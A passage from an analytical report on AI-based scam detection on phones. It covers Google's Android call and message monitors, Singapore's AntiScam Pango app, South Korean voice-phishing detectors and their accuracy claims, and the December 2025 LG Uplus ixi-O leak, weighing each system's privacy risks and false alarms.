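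Using these reports for training could also reinforce the monitor's mistakes. If the phone labels an honest message from a charity as a likely scam, the user may believe the label and report the message, giving Google another example that trains the model to flag charities. Users can correct this by reporting that a message is not spam, but someone who believes a false warning has no reason to do so.

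Google also seems to have some information about alerts that users don't report. HelenTech cites Google's claim that its scam detection flags over 5 million suspicious calls and texts a month. To know this, Google must either receive some signal from phones that raise an alert or make an estimate from a sample. A count doesn't have to include anyone's name or words, and Google's promise about calls concerns audio and transcripts. Still, how Google gets the number matters under Muffett's strict standard that no log or signal should leave the phone.

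### From warning the user to acting for her

Many phone scammers try to gain access to the victim's phone, which may let them empty her bank account after the call ends. In May 2025, Google began blocking certain actions during calls with people outside the user's contacts. The user can't turn off Play Protect, Android's check for harmful apps, or give an app accessibility permissions, which can let it read and control the screen. She also can't install an app for the first time from outside Google's store, for example from a web browser. Sharma reports that in December 2026 Google also began blocking developer options, a menu of technical settings, during these calls.

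The phone can apply these blocks without a model interpreting the call. It only has to check that a call is in progress, that the other person isn't a contact and that the user is trying to change a particular setting. The effects of a false positive are therefore fairly predictable. For example, a blind customer whose phone company is helping her set up a screen reader might have to hang up, change the setting and call back, which would be annoying and perhaps confusing, but still possible.

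Google has used warnings where a block would be more disruptive. In a British pilot with Monzo, NatWest and Revolut, customers who opened their banking app while sharing their screen with an unknown caller saw a warning and a button that ended both the call and the screen sharing. Fraudsters also use call forwarding to intercept one-time passwords. Android blocks apps from turning on forwarding in the background, but only warns users who type a forwarding code themselves.

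The most forceful measure ends a call without asking the user. TechRepublic's *Google Launches New Android Security Features to Fight Scams, Theft* (2026) reported on the plan in May, and by October Google had partnered with several banks, including Banco do Brasil. When a call seems to come from a participating bank, Android checks with the bank's app whether the bank placed it. If the bank did not, Android ends the call and alerts the user.

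This check verifies a call's origin without transcribing the conversation. It can stop a fraudster before he speaks, and it doesn't reveal whether a caller is talking about savings or abortion. A bank's answer about its own call should be more reliable than a model's estimate that a conversation resembles fraud, so there is a better case for acting automatically on the bank's answer.

The origin check can still stop a genuine call if the bank is calling through an outside company that its app doesn't recognise, or if the bank's verification system fails during an outage. The customer could not override the decision at the time, and the call she missed might be about a theft from her account. The check can also miss fraudulent calls. It probably identifies supposed bank calls by their number, since it can work before anyone speaks. If so, a fraudster who uses an ordinary number and says he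 works for the bank will get through, and only a monitor that listens to the conversation could catch him.

Google's Call Screen answers calls from unknown callers and asks who is there. On the Pixel 11 and later in the United States, it uses Gemini Nano to ask follow-up questions when the caller is vague. The user sees a live transcript and can decide whether to answer. This is more intrusive for an honest caller than silent monitoring, but it gives her better notice than a beep, because she can tell that she is being questioned before she speaks to the user.

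Message scanning has long taken some action automatically. Google Messages can put a suspected scam straight into the spam folder, according to Android Central's *Google Messages now has smarter detection to tackle tricky scam messages*. Unlike the blocked settings and ended calls, this step depends on a judgement about content, which determines what the user sees first, so a genuine job offer wrongly sent to the spam folder might go unread for weeks.

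### Whittaker's objection after two and a half years

The table separates the kinds of growth between May 2024 and December 2026.

| Kind of growth | Has it happened? |
|---|---|
| Reach | Yes, to more countries, manufacturers and chat apps |
| Place of processing | Yes for messages, if the user opts in; Google still promises to analyse calls on the phone |
| Force of action | Yes, but Google ends calls and blocks settings without judging what people say |
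| Subject matter | More kinds of fraud, but no known use of scam detection for other topics |
| Who receives verdicts | Still the user; Google and phone companies learn of conversations that she reports |

The entry on subject matter needs two qualifications. First, Google announced in October 2024 that Google Messages would blur nude images, by default for users under 18 and by choice for adults. This feature is separate from scam detection, but it means the same app now checks private messages for something other than fraud. Second, detecting more kinds of fraud requires the model to assess more of people's lives. To tell romance baiting from an ordinary romance, it has to assess how two people flirt, confide in each other and talk about money, even though it is still looking for a scam.

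Neither change is close to Whittaker's examples. Google has made no known move towards monitoring abortion or whistleblowing, which is some evidence that it has not wanted to. This is weaker evidence about what a government might demand, and no evidence about whether the technology could do such monitoring, which was Whittaker's main point. An outsider would also struggle to notice if an update added a topic to the model.

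Kobeissi's position has become harder to apply. He asked for evidence of changed policy, and Google now sends some conversations off the phone, a change on the point that mattered most to him. He could still defend Enhanced protection, because he objected to transmission "without user consent" and users must choose this setting. But that defence would depend on Google keeping the setting optional. Google already turns on message and notification scanning by default, which would be a precedent for doing the same with Enhanced protection.

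The move to the cloud could also make it easier to switch the model from scams to another subject. Google can update a model on its own servers without changing anything on users' phones, so a researcher would have no new version to extract and compare with the old one. To use Enhanced protection against people who discuss abortion, a government would have to make Google change what the cloud model looks for and then get the model's verdicts out of Private AI Compute. The second step would be harder if that system works as Google describes.

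## Singapore's government app for scam messages

AntiScam Pango is an Android app that reads incoming SMS, WhatsApp and Telegram messages on the user's phone and warns them about likely scams. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, developed it with Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory, and presented a test version on 4 November 2026. Installing it is voluntary.

The app's team answers questions from the public on a government website under the name PANGO. The team calls the app "experimental" and says that ScamShield, an older government app, is the right choice for most people.

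### Why a government built it

Singapore has lost more than S$4 billion to scams since 2019, according to the Thai news site Posttoday (2026), which attributes 80% of these losses to fraudsters who befriended their victims in conversation. Ordinary security software can easily miss such scams because the messages may contain no malicious link or file. Punto Informatico's *Google crea AI anti-truffa che analizza i messaggi sullo smartphone* gives the example of a fake recruiter who exchanges ordinary messages with a job seeker for days before asking for a processing fee.

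Many of these conversations happen in encrypted apps. WhatsApp and Telegram accounted for about 23% of all scam cases reported in 2025, according to police figures in AsiaOne's *Combatting scams* (2026). Siew (2026) explains in *Google partners Singapore government for latest AI tools to fight scams* that existing malware scans run in the cloud and skip encrypted messages, so GovTech and DeepMind moved the analysis to the phone. An employee profiled in GovTech's *How Jian Ming is tackling scams at their roots* also mentions encrypted apps as a reason for exploring "device-level protection".

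Google was already offering scam warnings on many phones. It announced more on 14 October, the day it announced the Singapore project (Moon, 2026, *Android will use Gemini to warn you about scammy messages*). The Singaporean model's main advantage should be local knowledge. Siew writes that its makers train it on local data so it can recognise people posing as the country's banks, public institutions and well-known figures. A government can supply such data fairly easily because victims report scams to it.

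If scams decline after the release, the app may not be the cause. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) describes a downward trend that had already continued through the first half of the year.

### How the app reads encrypted chats

*On-Device AI Against Scams* (Geewax and de Andrés, 2026) promises that AntiScam Pango will intercept scams in private chats "with zero cloud data egress", meaning that no data leaves the phone for a cloud server. The app works without any help from WhatsApp. Like Google's notification check, it reads the decrypted preview text in WhatsApp's notifications. It does this through Android's notification listener, a feature that lets an app see other apps' notifications as they arrive if the user permits it. According to PANGO, the app cannot open the messaging apps, scroll through old chats or see anything from before its installation.

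This method doesn't break the encryption, since the app needs no key and WhatsApp still can't read the message. But the sender's privacy now depends partly on software from a government agency.

A small, low-power program first checks each new message for warning signs. If it finds any, a version of Gemma, a family of models that Google lets others download and adapt, examines a wider set of messages. GovTech and DeepMind trained this version further on anonymised scam reports. It looks for manipulation, such as impersonation, time pressure and requests for one-time passwords. In the recruiter's case, the first program might ignore days of small talk but flag the fee. Gemma could then consider the earlier messages too.

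Since the app can't open old chats, those earlier messages presumably come from notifications it has saved. Phones don't normally show notifications for messages the user sends, so Gemma probably receives only the other person's half of the conversation. This could cause false alarms. For example, a landlord's message asking for a deposit by tonight looks more suspicious without the tenant's message just before it asking how to pay.

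When the app finds a likely scam, it shows an alert with the reasons, according to Radar Digital's *AntiScam Pango* (2026). It does not block or delete the message. The reasons are more useful than a label alone, because a user who reads that the sender may be posing as her landlord can check whether that is true.

Fraudsters also want access to the notification listener because it lets them read one-time passwords. Android Central's *Google aims to block shady financial fraud apps in new pilot program* reports that Google and Singapore's Cyber Security Agency began blocking apps from outside Google's store that ask for any of four risky permissions, including this one. AntiScam Pango comes from Google's store, so the block shouldn't affect it. But people who get used to granting this permission to an anti-scam app may be easier to fool with a fake one.

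The permission also covers more than the app uses. PANGO says the app scans only SMS, WhatsApp and Telegram, and that users can turn off scanning for each, but the listener could also give it notifications from other apps. PANGO's *Will you add more apps?* says the team is considering which platforms to add next. Users who have already granted the permission might not have to approve anything further when the team adds one.

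### The 89% figure

Posttoday reports that the app identifies scammers with 89% *khwam maenyam*, a Thai term that can mean either accuracy or precision. If the figure is precision, 11 of every 100 alerts are false. If it is accuracy, 11 of every 100 verdicts are wrong, and in everyday use most of these would be false alarms because nearly all messages are legitimate. The wording is informal enough that the original figure could also have been recall, in which case the app misses 11 of every 100 scams.

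Posttoday does not give a false positive rate or describe the test. It also says the model had been available since 14 October, while CNA's *GovTech and Google DeepMind developing real-time detection of AI scams on devices* (2026) described it that day as still in development. Punto Informatico noted the same day that Google had not yet given detailed figures on the system's effectiveness or its false alarms. The 89% figure may well be genuine, but it is weak evidence of how the app performs on people's phones.

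The figure might also describe Gemma alone, which checks a scam only if the first program flags it. If the first program flagged 90% of scams and Gemma then identified 89% of those, together they would catch about 80%. The first program has several chances to flag a long scam, so the combined rate might be higher.

The choice of test data would matter just as much. Scam reports are a good source of scams, except for those that no victim recognised or reported. Testers also need innocent conversations to measure false alarms, and scam reports contain few of these. According to Punto Informatico, GovTech and DeepMind did not use citizens' private conversations for training. This protects privacy but makes it harder to find out how the model reacts to a family arguing about money or a friend asking for a loan. Volunteers could donate chats for testing, though they would need permission from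 the other people in them.

### Missed scams and false alarms

The app can check only messages that produce a notification. PANGO's *Are there messages the app might miss?* warns that the app may not scan messages in a muted chat, or messages that arrive while the user is reading the conversation. The second gap could be serious because a victim may have the chat open and be replying within seconds when the fraudster asks for money, so the app might never scan the most important message.

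A fraudster who knows this can keep the victim in the chat, or persuade her to move to Signal, WeChat or another app that AntiScam Pango does not scan. He can also put his request in a picture, since the notification may then contain no text worth checking. Radar Digital reports that the model mainly recognises scams in English, so writing in another language may be enough to avoid detection. People who chat in Singapore's other official languages, Malay, Mandarin and Tamil, therefore get less protection from the app.

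Many people can't use the app. It requires Android 12 and at least 6 gigabytes of memory (PANGO recommends 8), which excludes many older and cheaper phones. There is no iPhone version because Apple does not give apps a similar way to read notification text. The team says it is looking for another way.

PANGO also warns that the model "will sometimes get it wrong in both directions", and tells users to treat an alert as a reason to slow down. PANGO's *Will the app warn me about someone in my contacts?* explains that AntiScam Pango checks messages even from saved contacts, since a fraudster may have taken over a friend's account or phone. This covers a case that Google's call monitor leaves out, but it also means that the app reads far more innocent conversations, so a larger share of its alerts will probably be false. Users can let the app see their contact list to reduce unnecessary alerts.

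A false alarm should usually do little harm if users follow the official advice. PANGO's *What should I do if a message is flagged as suspicious?* tells them not to reply, and to contact the supposed sender through an official hotline or a number they already have. This takes a few minutes if the message is from a bank. It is harder if users know the sender only through the chat, as with a new employer or a buyer on a second-hand site. A false alarm about a government message would also be awkward, because one part of the government would be telling users to distrust another.

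### What stays on the phone and what leaves it

The app keeps the messages it has scanned so users can look back at them. Users choose how long it keeps them, and PANGO's *How long are scanned messages saved on my phone?* recommends 14 days.

| Information | Where it goes |
|---|---|
| Text of scanned messages | Stays on the phone for 7, 14 or 28 days |
| Contact list, if the user grants access | Stays on the phone |
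| A message that the user reports, with the sender's number or handle | Sent for review |
| "Aggregated information about scam patterns", if the user turns on analytics | Sent to the team's servers |
| Technical data that the app needs to operate | May leave the phone, according to Radar Digital |

The saved messages create a privacy risk even if nothing leaves the phone. Suppose a friend sends the user a WhatsApp message about her divorce and deletes it an hour later. AntiScam Pango's copy of the preview may remain for weeks, and a jealous partner or a police officer with access to the phone might find it. The friend probably doesn't know the copy exists. But the saved messages also let the user go back to an alert and judge whether it was right. Google's call monitor keeps nothing, so its users can't do this.

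The team gives inconsistent answers about what leaves the phone. PANGO's *Can anyone else see my private messages?* mentions only scam reports, while PANGO's *Does anything ever leave my phone?* also lists analytics, which is off by default. The first answer may be a simplification, but many worried users will read only that one, and it is wrong for anyone who has turned analytics on.

The analytics data does not include the contents of messages. What it could reveal about a user depends on where it is aggregated. The phone might add up its own alerts and send a total, such as four suspected investment scams on Telegram in a week. If the server could link that total to the user, GovTech would learn that she was probably talking to a fraudster or, if the alerts were false, that she often discussed investments. Repeated alerts about romance scams would suggest that she was looking for a partner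 online. If GovTech could see only combined totals from thousands of phones, it would learn almost nothing about her, but the system would have to combine the data without exposing each phone's total. PANGO does not specify which method the app uses, or whether the data includes anything that identifies the phone.

These totals would help the team notice a new kind of scam but would be less useful for finding errors, because a count of alerts doesn't show how many were false. AntiScam Pango meets Muffett's standard that no log or signal should leave the phone only if analytics is off and any technical data includes nothing about alerts.

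### A government-made reader of private chats

Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, argued when announcing the project that "we can provide stronger protection while preserving privacy". There is a good case for her view, since people choose to install the app, only they see its alerts, and they can withdraw its permissions at any time. A government also has reasons to protect people a phone maker might neglect, such as speakers of a language with few users, although the current version of the app does not yet do much for them.

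Like people who call someone with Google's monitor, the people who write to the user have made no such choice, but here no beep alerts them to the monitoring. It also matters more who made the software, because a government can use private messages to prosecute people, whereas a company might use them to sell advertising. A user who criticises a minister in a WhatsApp group, or receives a message from someone who does, has reason to care about this even if she trusts the current version.

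PANGO's *Can the government read my messages?* answers "No", because the model runs on the phone. The app needs no internet connection to scan messages, so users can test part of this answer by turning off their data connection and asking a friend to send an SMS that looks like a scam. Google's on-device checks can be tested the same way. The test would not show whether the app sends anything once the connection returns, or how later versions behave. The model downloads when the user installs the app, but Siew reports that its makers will keep training it as scams change. Phones will need to receive the new versions, and any of them could be made to detect messages about other subjects.

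Singapore has been through a similar dispute. In 2020 the government said it would use data from TraceTogether, its Covid-19 contact-tracing programme, only for contact tracing. In January 2021 it confirmed that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations, and after a public outcry Parliament limited this to serious crimes. AntiScam Pango's design protects against such a change better than a promise would, because the police can't get messages from GovTech that it never received. They could still ask for submitted reports, though, and might find the saved messages on a seized phone.

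### A possible merger with ScamShield

ScamShield blocks calls and filters SMS from numbers that people have already reported. Users can also submit suspicious messages for checking, including screenshots from WhatsApp or Telegram. AntiScam Pango complements ScamShield because it can catch fraudsters whom nobody has reported. Wong (2026) reports in *GovTech's new AntiScam Pango app analyses notifications to flag suspicious conversations* that GovTech will explore combining the two apps. GovTech has announced no timeline, according to Radar Digital.

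A merger would bring AntiScam Pango's message reader to many more people, but the two apps have different rules about when a message leaves the phone. In AntiScam Pango, a message leaves only when the user reports it. When ScamShield launched on Android, Singapore Police Force (2022) said that scam SMSes the app detected would go to the police and the National Crime Prevention Council to keep its database up to date. If the merged app applied ScamShield's 2022 rule to WhatsApp messages too, a false positive could send part of an innocent encrypted chat to the police.

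The government team that built ScamShield says in Open Government Products' *Feature work & Initiatives* that it has begun sharing report data with GovTech's anti-scam system. ScamShield's *Privacy Statement* also preserves the government's legal rights to "collect, use or disclose any data without your consent". This may be standard legal wording, but it would be uncomfortable in an app that reads private chats.

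ScamShield is more limited in one respect, because it cannot read SMSes from saved contacts. A merged app would have to either adopt this limit and miss scams sent from contacts' hijacked accounts, or drop it. Existing ScamShield users would at least notice part of the change, because Android would require them to grant access to notifications before the app could read their WhatsApp messages.

### The August 2026 codes of practice

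In August 2026, before Singapore announced AntiScam Pango, its police issued codes of practice under the Online Criminal Harms Act. The messaging code places new duties on the companies that run WhatsApp, Telegram, WeChat, iMessage, FaceTime, Google Messages and Google Meet.

These services can meet all the duties that AsiaOne lists without scanning the content of messages. By 30 September they had to stop fake accounts from using names or profile pictures to pose as government officials. By 31 January 2027 they must also ask users for consent before a stranger can add them to a group, show warnings about unknown or suspicious accounts, and let users silence, filter or block messages and calls from unknown numbers. They can do all of this by checking profiles, contact lists and account behaviour, so WhatsApp can warn that a message comes from a stranger without reading it.

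The code for social media regulates content more closely, requiring platforms to keep out advertisements they have reason to suspect of promoting scams. But advertisements are meant for the public, so checking them doesn't require anyone to open a private conversation.

A company that breaks a code may be ordered to fix the problem, and it can be fined up to S$1 million if it ignores the order without a reasonable excuse. A bill introduced on 4 August could raise the maximum penalty to S$10 million for each breach of an anti-scam duty. A service might respond to fines of that size by scanning messages on users' phones as a precaution, but warnings based on account behaviour would be cheaper and less controversial.

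Singapore has so far kept content scanning voluntary, whereas the European Commission proposed compulsory scanning for child abuse material. If AntiScam Pango works well, ministers could find it harder to accept a messaging company's claim that it can't detect scams in encrypted chats. They could then revise the code to require a similar detector inside WhatsApp, so users could no longer choose whether to install one.

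## South Korea's voice phishing detectors and what their accuracy figures mean

Companies built South Korea's monitors, and public agencies helped by supplying recordings of real fraudsters. The monitors are meant to detect voice phishing, which is phone fraud in which the caller poses as a bank, an official, a relative or someone else the victim trusts. Police recorded 23,360 cases in 2025, according to *AI 보이스피싱 탐지, 대통령상 받았다* (박, 2026). Victims lost 1.26 trillion won, a little under $1 billion and 47% more than in 2024.

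On 12 February 2026, shortly before Lunar New Year, the science ministry urged people to use call monitors from Samsung and the three mobile operators, SK Telecom, KT and LG Uplus. Asia Business Daily's *Voice Phishing Surging Over Lunar New Year, Detected in Real Time* reports that all four analyse calls on the phone, not on a server. However, a December 2025 leak from LG Uplus's app raised doubts about how much stays on the phone. KT and LG Uplus have also published accuracy figures, which Google does not appear to have done for its call monitor.

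### Four monitors and their users

| Company | App | How users get it | What it checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | Phone | Built into Galaxy phones with recent software; on by default | Content; permission for voice matching since July 2026 |
| SK Telecom | A.Dot | Users must turn detection on | Content and offenders' voices |
| KT | Whowho | Works on any Android phone, with a second app for call recording | Content, offenders' voices and synthetic speech |
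| LG Uplus | ixi-O | The operator's own calling app | Content, offenders' voices and synthetic speech |

Samsung's monitor probably covers the most people because users don't have to install or turn on anything. It examines only calls from unknown numbers. SK Telecom's monitor also skips official business numbers listed in the app's directory, according to Asia Business Daily's *A.Dot Adds AI Voice Phishing Detection Feature... Immediate Alerts for Suspicious Calls*. This should prevent many false alarms about genuine calls from banks, but the monitor would also skip a call from a fraudster who faked a listed number.

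Samsung and SK Telecom both use two levels of alert, a milder one for suspicious calls and a stronger one for likely phishing. On SK Telecom's app, a user who thinks the alert is wrong can tap "Not Voice Phishing". If she doesn't, the app treats the alert as correct. It labels the number after the call and warns her if she gets another call from it or tries to call it. If the app wrongly flags a call from her clinic and she is too busy talking to tap the button, she may hesitate to answer the clinic's next call.

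### Words, known voices and synthetic speech

The oldest of the three methods analyzes what the caller says. Mobile World Live reported that KT's first version, from 2024, transcribed speech and used a small language model to find statements related to financial fraud. LG Uplus's version uses several models, according to *Case Study* from GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association. One detects when someone is speaking, another transcribes the words, and a compact language model classifies the conversation as fraud or not.

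In November 2026, KT released a version that also considers the caller's speed and tone. *KT, AI로 보이스피싱 잡는다…고객보호 브랜드 ‘안심365’ 선봬* (차, 2026) reports that it shows the user the reasons for a warning. Tone might expose a fraudster who has learned to avoid suspicious words. But an anxious relative or a hurried bank clerk can also speak fast, so the extra information could cause false alarms as well as prevent them.

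Voice matching compares a caller's voice with recordings of offenders, regardless of what the caller says. Software turns each recording into a voiceprint, a list of numbers that describes how the voice sounds. During a call, the phone computes the caller's voiceprint and raises an alert if it is similar enough to an offender's. KT launched this in July 2025 with recordings from the National Forensic Service, according to Financial News' *Detecting Altered Voices with AI* (2025).

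Voice matching can catch a known fraudster who has a new script and a new phone number, but it can't recognise someone whose voice isn't on the list. New numbers are a problem in South Korea. *Why Can’t Telco Stop ‘010’ Voice Phishing Calls?* (Kim, 2026) reported that operators there faced criticism for failing to block voice phishing from "010" numbers, the kind ordinary mobile phones use.

A longer list catches more offenders but also creates more chances for a false match. Suppose an innocent caller has a one-in-a-million chance of matching any particular offender. Her chance of matching at least one is about 1 in 1,000 if the list has 1,000 offenders, and about 1 in 100 if it has 10,000.

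A fraudster can avoid voice matching by speaking through software that generates a different voice, which synthetic speech detection is meant to catch. LG Uplus's Anti-DeepVoice checks for unnatural pronunciation and abnormal frequency patterns, and needs about five seconds of audio. According to Asia Business Daily's *Catching Voice Phishing in Just 5 Seconds... LG Uplus Commercializes 'Anti-DeepVoice'*, the company trained it on about 3,000 hours of audio from some 2 million calls. That averages 5.4 seconds per call, so the training samples were probably short clips too.

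A synthetic voice doesn't prove fraud. A delivery firm may use one for automated calls, and a person who has lost the ability to speak may use one to talk. LG Uplus's own app can answer unknown callers with an AI. This detector also can't catch a human fraudster who reads from a script in his own voice.

In December 2026, South Korea's Telecommunications Technology Association adopted a standard for testing watermarks, which speech generators can add to their output so that software can recognise it later. The test checks whether software can still find the watermark in a recording damaged by noise or poor sound quality, according to *AI 보이스피싱 탐지 기준 생긴다* (박, 2026). Operators could use the standard to compare watermarking tools, but a fraudster can choose a generator that adds no watermark. The standard doesn't measure how often a phishing monitor flags innocent calls.

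### The published figures

According to Kim's *Samsung Electronics, 3 mobile carriers detect voice phishing in real time*, KT reported a "detection accuracy" of 90.3% for the first three months of 2025 and 97.2% for the last three, and its monitor handled more than 46.8 million calls that year. Financial News gives a figure of 91.6% for the first half of the year, over about 14.6 million calls, but neither article defines accuracy.

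Kim's article also credits the monitor with preventing "3,000 voice phishing". The English text is an unreliable machine translation: it describes an offender's voice as "sexual" where the Korean almost certainly had the word for voiceprint. The number could mean 3,000 cases, or it could be a mistranslated sum of money, such as 300 billion won.

Other figures don't settle which reading is right. KT estimated that it had prevented 71 billion won of losses in the first half of 2025, and it aimed to prevent more than 200 billion a year. The average recorded case in 2025 cost about 54 million won, so 3,000 cases would come to roughly 160 billion won. Both readings are plausible in size, though 3,000 cases fits the English wording better. Either way, the number must be an estimate, because KT can't know how many of the people it warned would otherwise have paid.

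The GSMA case study reports a detection accuracy of 95% and about 5,500 detections a month for LG Uplus's system. GSMA's *LG Uplus*, another account of the same system, reports an average of 2,000 suspicious calls a month since November 2024, and 5,500 manipulated voices detected by Anti-DeepVoice within a month of its launch. The case study's figure may be that one month's count presented as a monthly rate, or detections may have risen. Neither account shows how many of the flagged calls were scams.

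According to the second account, Anti-DeepVoice also prevented an estimated 290 billion won of losses. That is about 53 million won for each of the 5,500 calls, close to the average loss in a recorded case. LG Uplus seems to have assumed that every flagged call was a fraud and would have succeeded. The estimate is hard to believe for one feature of one operator's app, because it is nearly three times what the whole country was losing each month. National losses were 642 billion won in the first half of 2025, or about 107 billion a month.

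### What a 2.8% error rate would do

KT has published neither a recall nor a false positive rate, so the following calculation is hypothetical. Suppose that 1 call in 10,000 is a scam, and that the monitor flags 97.2% of scams and 2.8% of innocent calls. The table applies these rates to 46.8 million calls.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam | 4,549 | 131 | 4,680 |
| Innocent | 1,310,269 | 45,485,051 | 46,795,320 |

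The monitor would catch about 4,550 scams and flag 1.31 million innocent calls. Its precision would be about 0.35%, so only one alert in 289 would be right. The base rate used here is a guess, but if KT's figure does mean 3,000 cases, KT's rate would be 1 call in 15,600, which is not far from it.

Catching more scams would hardly improve the precision. Even if the monitor caught all 4,680, precision would rise only to 0.36%. For half of the alerts to be right, the number of false alarms would have to fall to the number of scams caught:

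false positive rate = (recall × scams) ÷ innocent calls = (0.972 × 4,680) ÷ 46,795,320 ≈ 0.0097%

That is about 1 innocent call in 10,000, nearly 300 times lower than 2.8%. For nine in ten alerts to be correct, the monitor could flag only about 1 innocent call in 93,000.

Checking only calls from unknown callers makes this easier. Suppose four-fifths of the 46.8 million calls came from people in users' contacts and none of those were scams. Excluding those calls would raise the base rate to 1 in 2,000. With the same error rates, false alarms would fall to about 262,000 and precision would rise to 1.7%. The monitor could then wrongly flag about 1 in 2,000 innocent calls, and half of its alerts would still be correct. But KT's total may already exclude calls from contacts, in which case there would be no further gain.

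### What "accuracy" probably means

KT's users very probably did not receive 1.3 million false alarms in a year. If the monitor prevented 3,000 scams, that would be more than 400 false alarms for each one, and few people would keep such an app. The companies also probably don't mean by accuracy the share of all real calls that the monitor classifies correctly, because scams are so rare that a monitor that never raised an alert would score 99.99%.

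KT may have measured accuracy on a test set in which scams were much more common than in ordinary calls. That would explain how it could report steady progress each quarter without listening to customers' calls. LG Uplus's 95% may come from a similar test, since its language model sorts conversations into two classes. But if half of KT's test calls were scams, 97.2% accuracy could describe an excellent monitor that caught 94.4% of the scams with no false alarms, or one that caught every scam but that users would find unbearable because it flagged 5.6% of innocent calls.

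Accuracy could also mean precision, the share of alerts that were correct. If KT's monitor caught 3,000 scams with a precision of 97.2%, it raised fewer than 90 false alarms in the whole year. That would be remarkably few, and KT could know it only by finding out what happened after each alert. Or the figure could be recall, the share of scams that were caught, perhaps measured on calls that victims later reported. In that case it would not measure false alarms.

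A test set seems the most likely explanation, but the companies could settle the question with numbers they probably already have. KT has published the number of calls it analysed, and LG Uplus the number it flagged, but neither has published both. If either did, anyone could calculate the highest possible false positive rate by assuming that every alert was wrong.

We can do a rough version of this calculation for voice matching. The operators' services had raised 5,782 "dangerous voice" alerts by September 2026, according to 박's report on the prize. KT alone analysed about 32 million calls in the second half of 2025. If it matched voices on at least 25 million of them, the false positive rate was at most about 1 in 4,300, even if every alert was false. That is encouraging, but precision could still be low because very few callers are known offenders.

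Crime figures don't show how much the detectors help either. Voice phishing cases fell by about 40% and losses by 43% in the year after the government began a broad campaign against it, but measures other than the detectors probably account for much of the decline. 박 (2026), in *보이스피싱 피해 10개월째 감소…피해액 43%↓*, attributes it to the emergency blocking of criminals' phone numbers and the sharing of information about suspicious activity, among other things. In 2025, national losses rose even as KT's accuracy figure was rising.

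### Recordings of real offenders

Developers often struggle to get recordings of scam calls, but the South Korean state has many. In June 2024, six public bodies, including the privacy regulator and the National Forensic Service, agreed to let companies use data from real voice phishing calls, according to Asia Business Daily's *Breakthrough in Using Call Data for Developing AI to Prevent Voice Phishing*. LG Uplus also used damage reports from the Seoul police, according to the same newspaper's *LGU+ Receives Personal Information Protection Commission Award*. A monitor trained on these calls should recognise real Korean scams better than one trained on invented dialogues. But, like the scam reports used in Singapore, police recordings are a poor source of the innocent conversations needed to measure false alarms.

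A company can remove names and account numbers from a transcript and still use it to teach a model how fraudsters talk. LG Uplus removed them before training its model. Voice matching can't work with anonymous data, because a voiceprint identifies the speaker. South Korean privacy law treats voiceprints as sensitive information, so a company would normally need the offender's consent to use one, according to 이데일리's *"범인 동의 없어도 성문 분석"…AI 보이스피싱 방지 앱 나온다* (2026).

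The government solved this with a regulatory sandbox, which lets companies try out services that existing rules would otherwise prevent. The privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, spent ten months examining the design with KT and the forensic service. Under that design, software extracts features from an offender's voice that cannot be turned back into the recording, and only the phone compares these features with a caller's voice. The regulator also required measures against leaks and misuse.

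These protections are useful, but voice features can still identify a speaker even if they can't be turned back into audio. Someone who obtained the list, the matching software and a recording of a neighbour could check whether the neighbour was on the list. Matching on the phone may make the list more likely to leak, since each phone presumably has to hold a copy.

The government later extended the exemption to LG Uplus and SK Telecom, and in July 2026 to Samsung. A fast-track committee for projects that are substantially the same as earlier ones approved Samsung's exemption (박, 2026, *삼성전자·국과수, 목소리 지문으로 보이스피싱 탐지*). The technology may well be the same, but its reach differs because KT's users had to install two apps, while Samsung's monitor is on by default. If Samsung also turns voice matching on by default, many owners' phones will compare callers with a list of criminals even though the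 owners never asked for it.

The regulator's ten-month review is far better than a company's unsupported promise. However, the regulator won a presidential prize in November 2026 for its part in the project, and it had earlier given LG Uplus an award for a system that included ixi-O's phishing detection. An agency that shares the credit for a service has less reason to look hard for the service's failures. The review also seems to have focused on privacy, so someone else would still need to test the error rates.

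### The innocent caller's voice

The exemption deals with the consent of offenders, but a phone can't identify an offender without first analysing the caller's voice. It therefore has to compute a voiceprint for every caller it checks, and almost all of them are innocent. Even if the phone deletes the voiceprint at once, this is more intrusive than looking for suspicious words, and the caller has had no chance to refuse.

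If a clerk's voice closely resembles an offender's, many phones could also falsely flag her, day after day, whatever she says. She can't easily change her voice, though she could rephrase words that set off a content detector.

It is unclear how she could discover or correct the problem. It is also unclear who counts as an offender. Asia Business Daily says LG Uplus's list contains "reported criminal voiceprints", which might include those of people who have not been convicted. Someone wrongly reported would have an even stronger complaint than someone who only sounds like a fraudster.

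### Alerts that reach families and banks

In South Korea, people other than the user sometimes learn what a detector has found. LG Uplus has added a family protection alert to ixi-O. In May 2025, KT signed an agreement with the Korea Federation of Banks to give banks data about detected calls, so that a bank could respond to an alert by monitoring an account and blocking withdrawals.

Involving banks helps because some victims trust the caller more than an alert on their phone, and the usual advice to call the bank back can fail. The GSMA account of LG Uplus's work describes malicious apps that intercept a victim's calls and redirect them to the criminals, even calls to 112, the police emergency number. A bank that already knows about the suspicious call can stop the transfer without reaching the customer.

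Automatic blocking also makes false alarms much more harmful. A user can ignore a mistaken pop-up, but a blocked withdrawal might stop her from paying a deposit on a flat that day. With the hypothetical error rates above, automatic blocking would be unworkable, and even if half the alerts were correct, the rest would still block legitimate payments. Banks could reduce the harm by acting on an alert only when their own data also looks suspicious, for example when it shows a large transfer to an account the customer has never paid before.

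A bank can act only if information about the call leaves the phone. KT can keep its promise not to send out the recording and still tell a bank that a particular customer has probably been talking to a criminal.

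## The LG Uplus leak and the meaning of "on-device"

LG Uplus also promised to keep call recordings off its servers, and it seems to have kept that promise at the time. But its calling app, ixi-O, sent text to a server. In December 2025 the company accidentally showed summaries of some customers' calls to strangers, and it then had to explain which parts of its "on-device" app ran elsewhere.

### How strangers came to see the summaries

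On 2 December 2025, a technician improving ixi-O misconfigured a cache, a temporary store that lets a server answer repeated requests quickly. From 8 p.m. that day until 10:59 the next morning, the app showed 101 users information about the calls of 36 other customers. Each customer's information reached between one and six strangers, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"On-Device AI, Supposedly Secure"... LG Uplus 'Iksio' Personal Information Leak*.

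All 101 had just installed or reinstalled the app, which suggests how the error worked. A fresh copy of ixi-O has no call history, so it has to fetch the customer's saved summaries from the server. A misconfigured cache can fail to distinguish between customers' requests and send one customer the reply meant for another. Phones that already held their owners' summaries had nothing to fetch. LG Uplus has not published enough technical detail to confirm this explanation.

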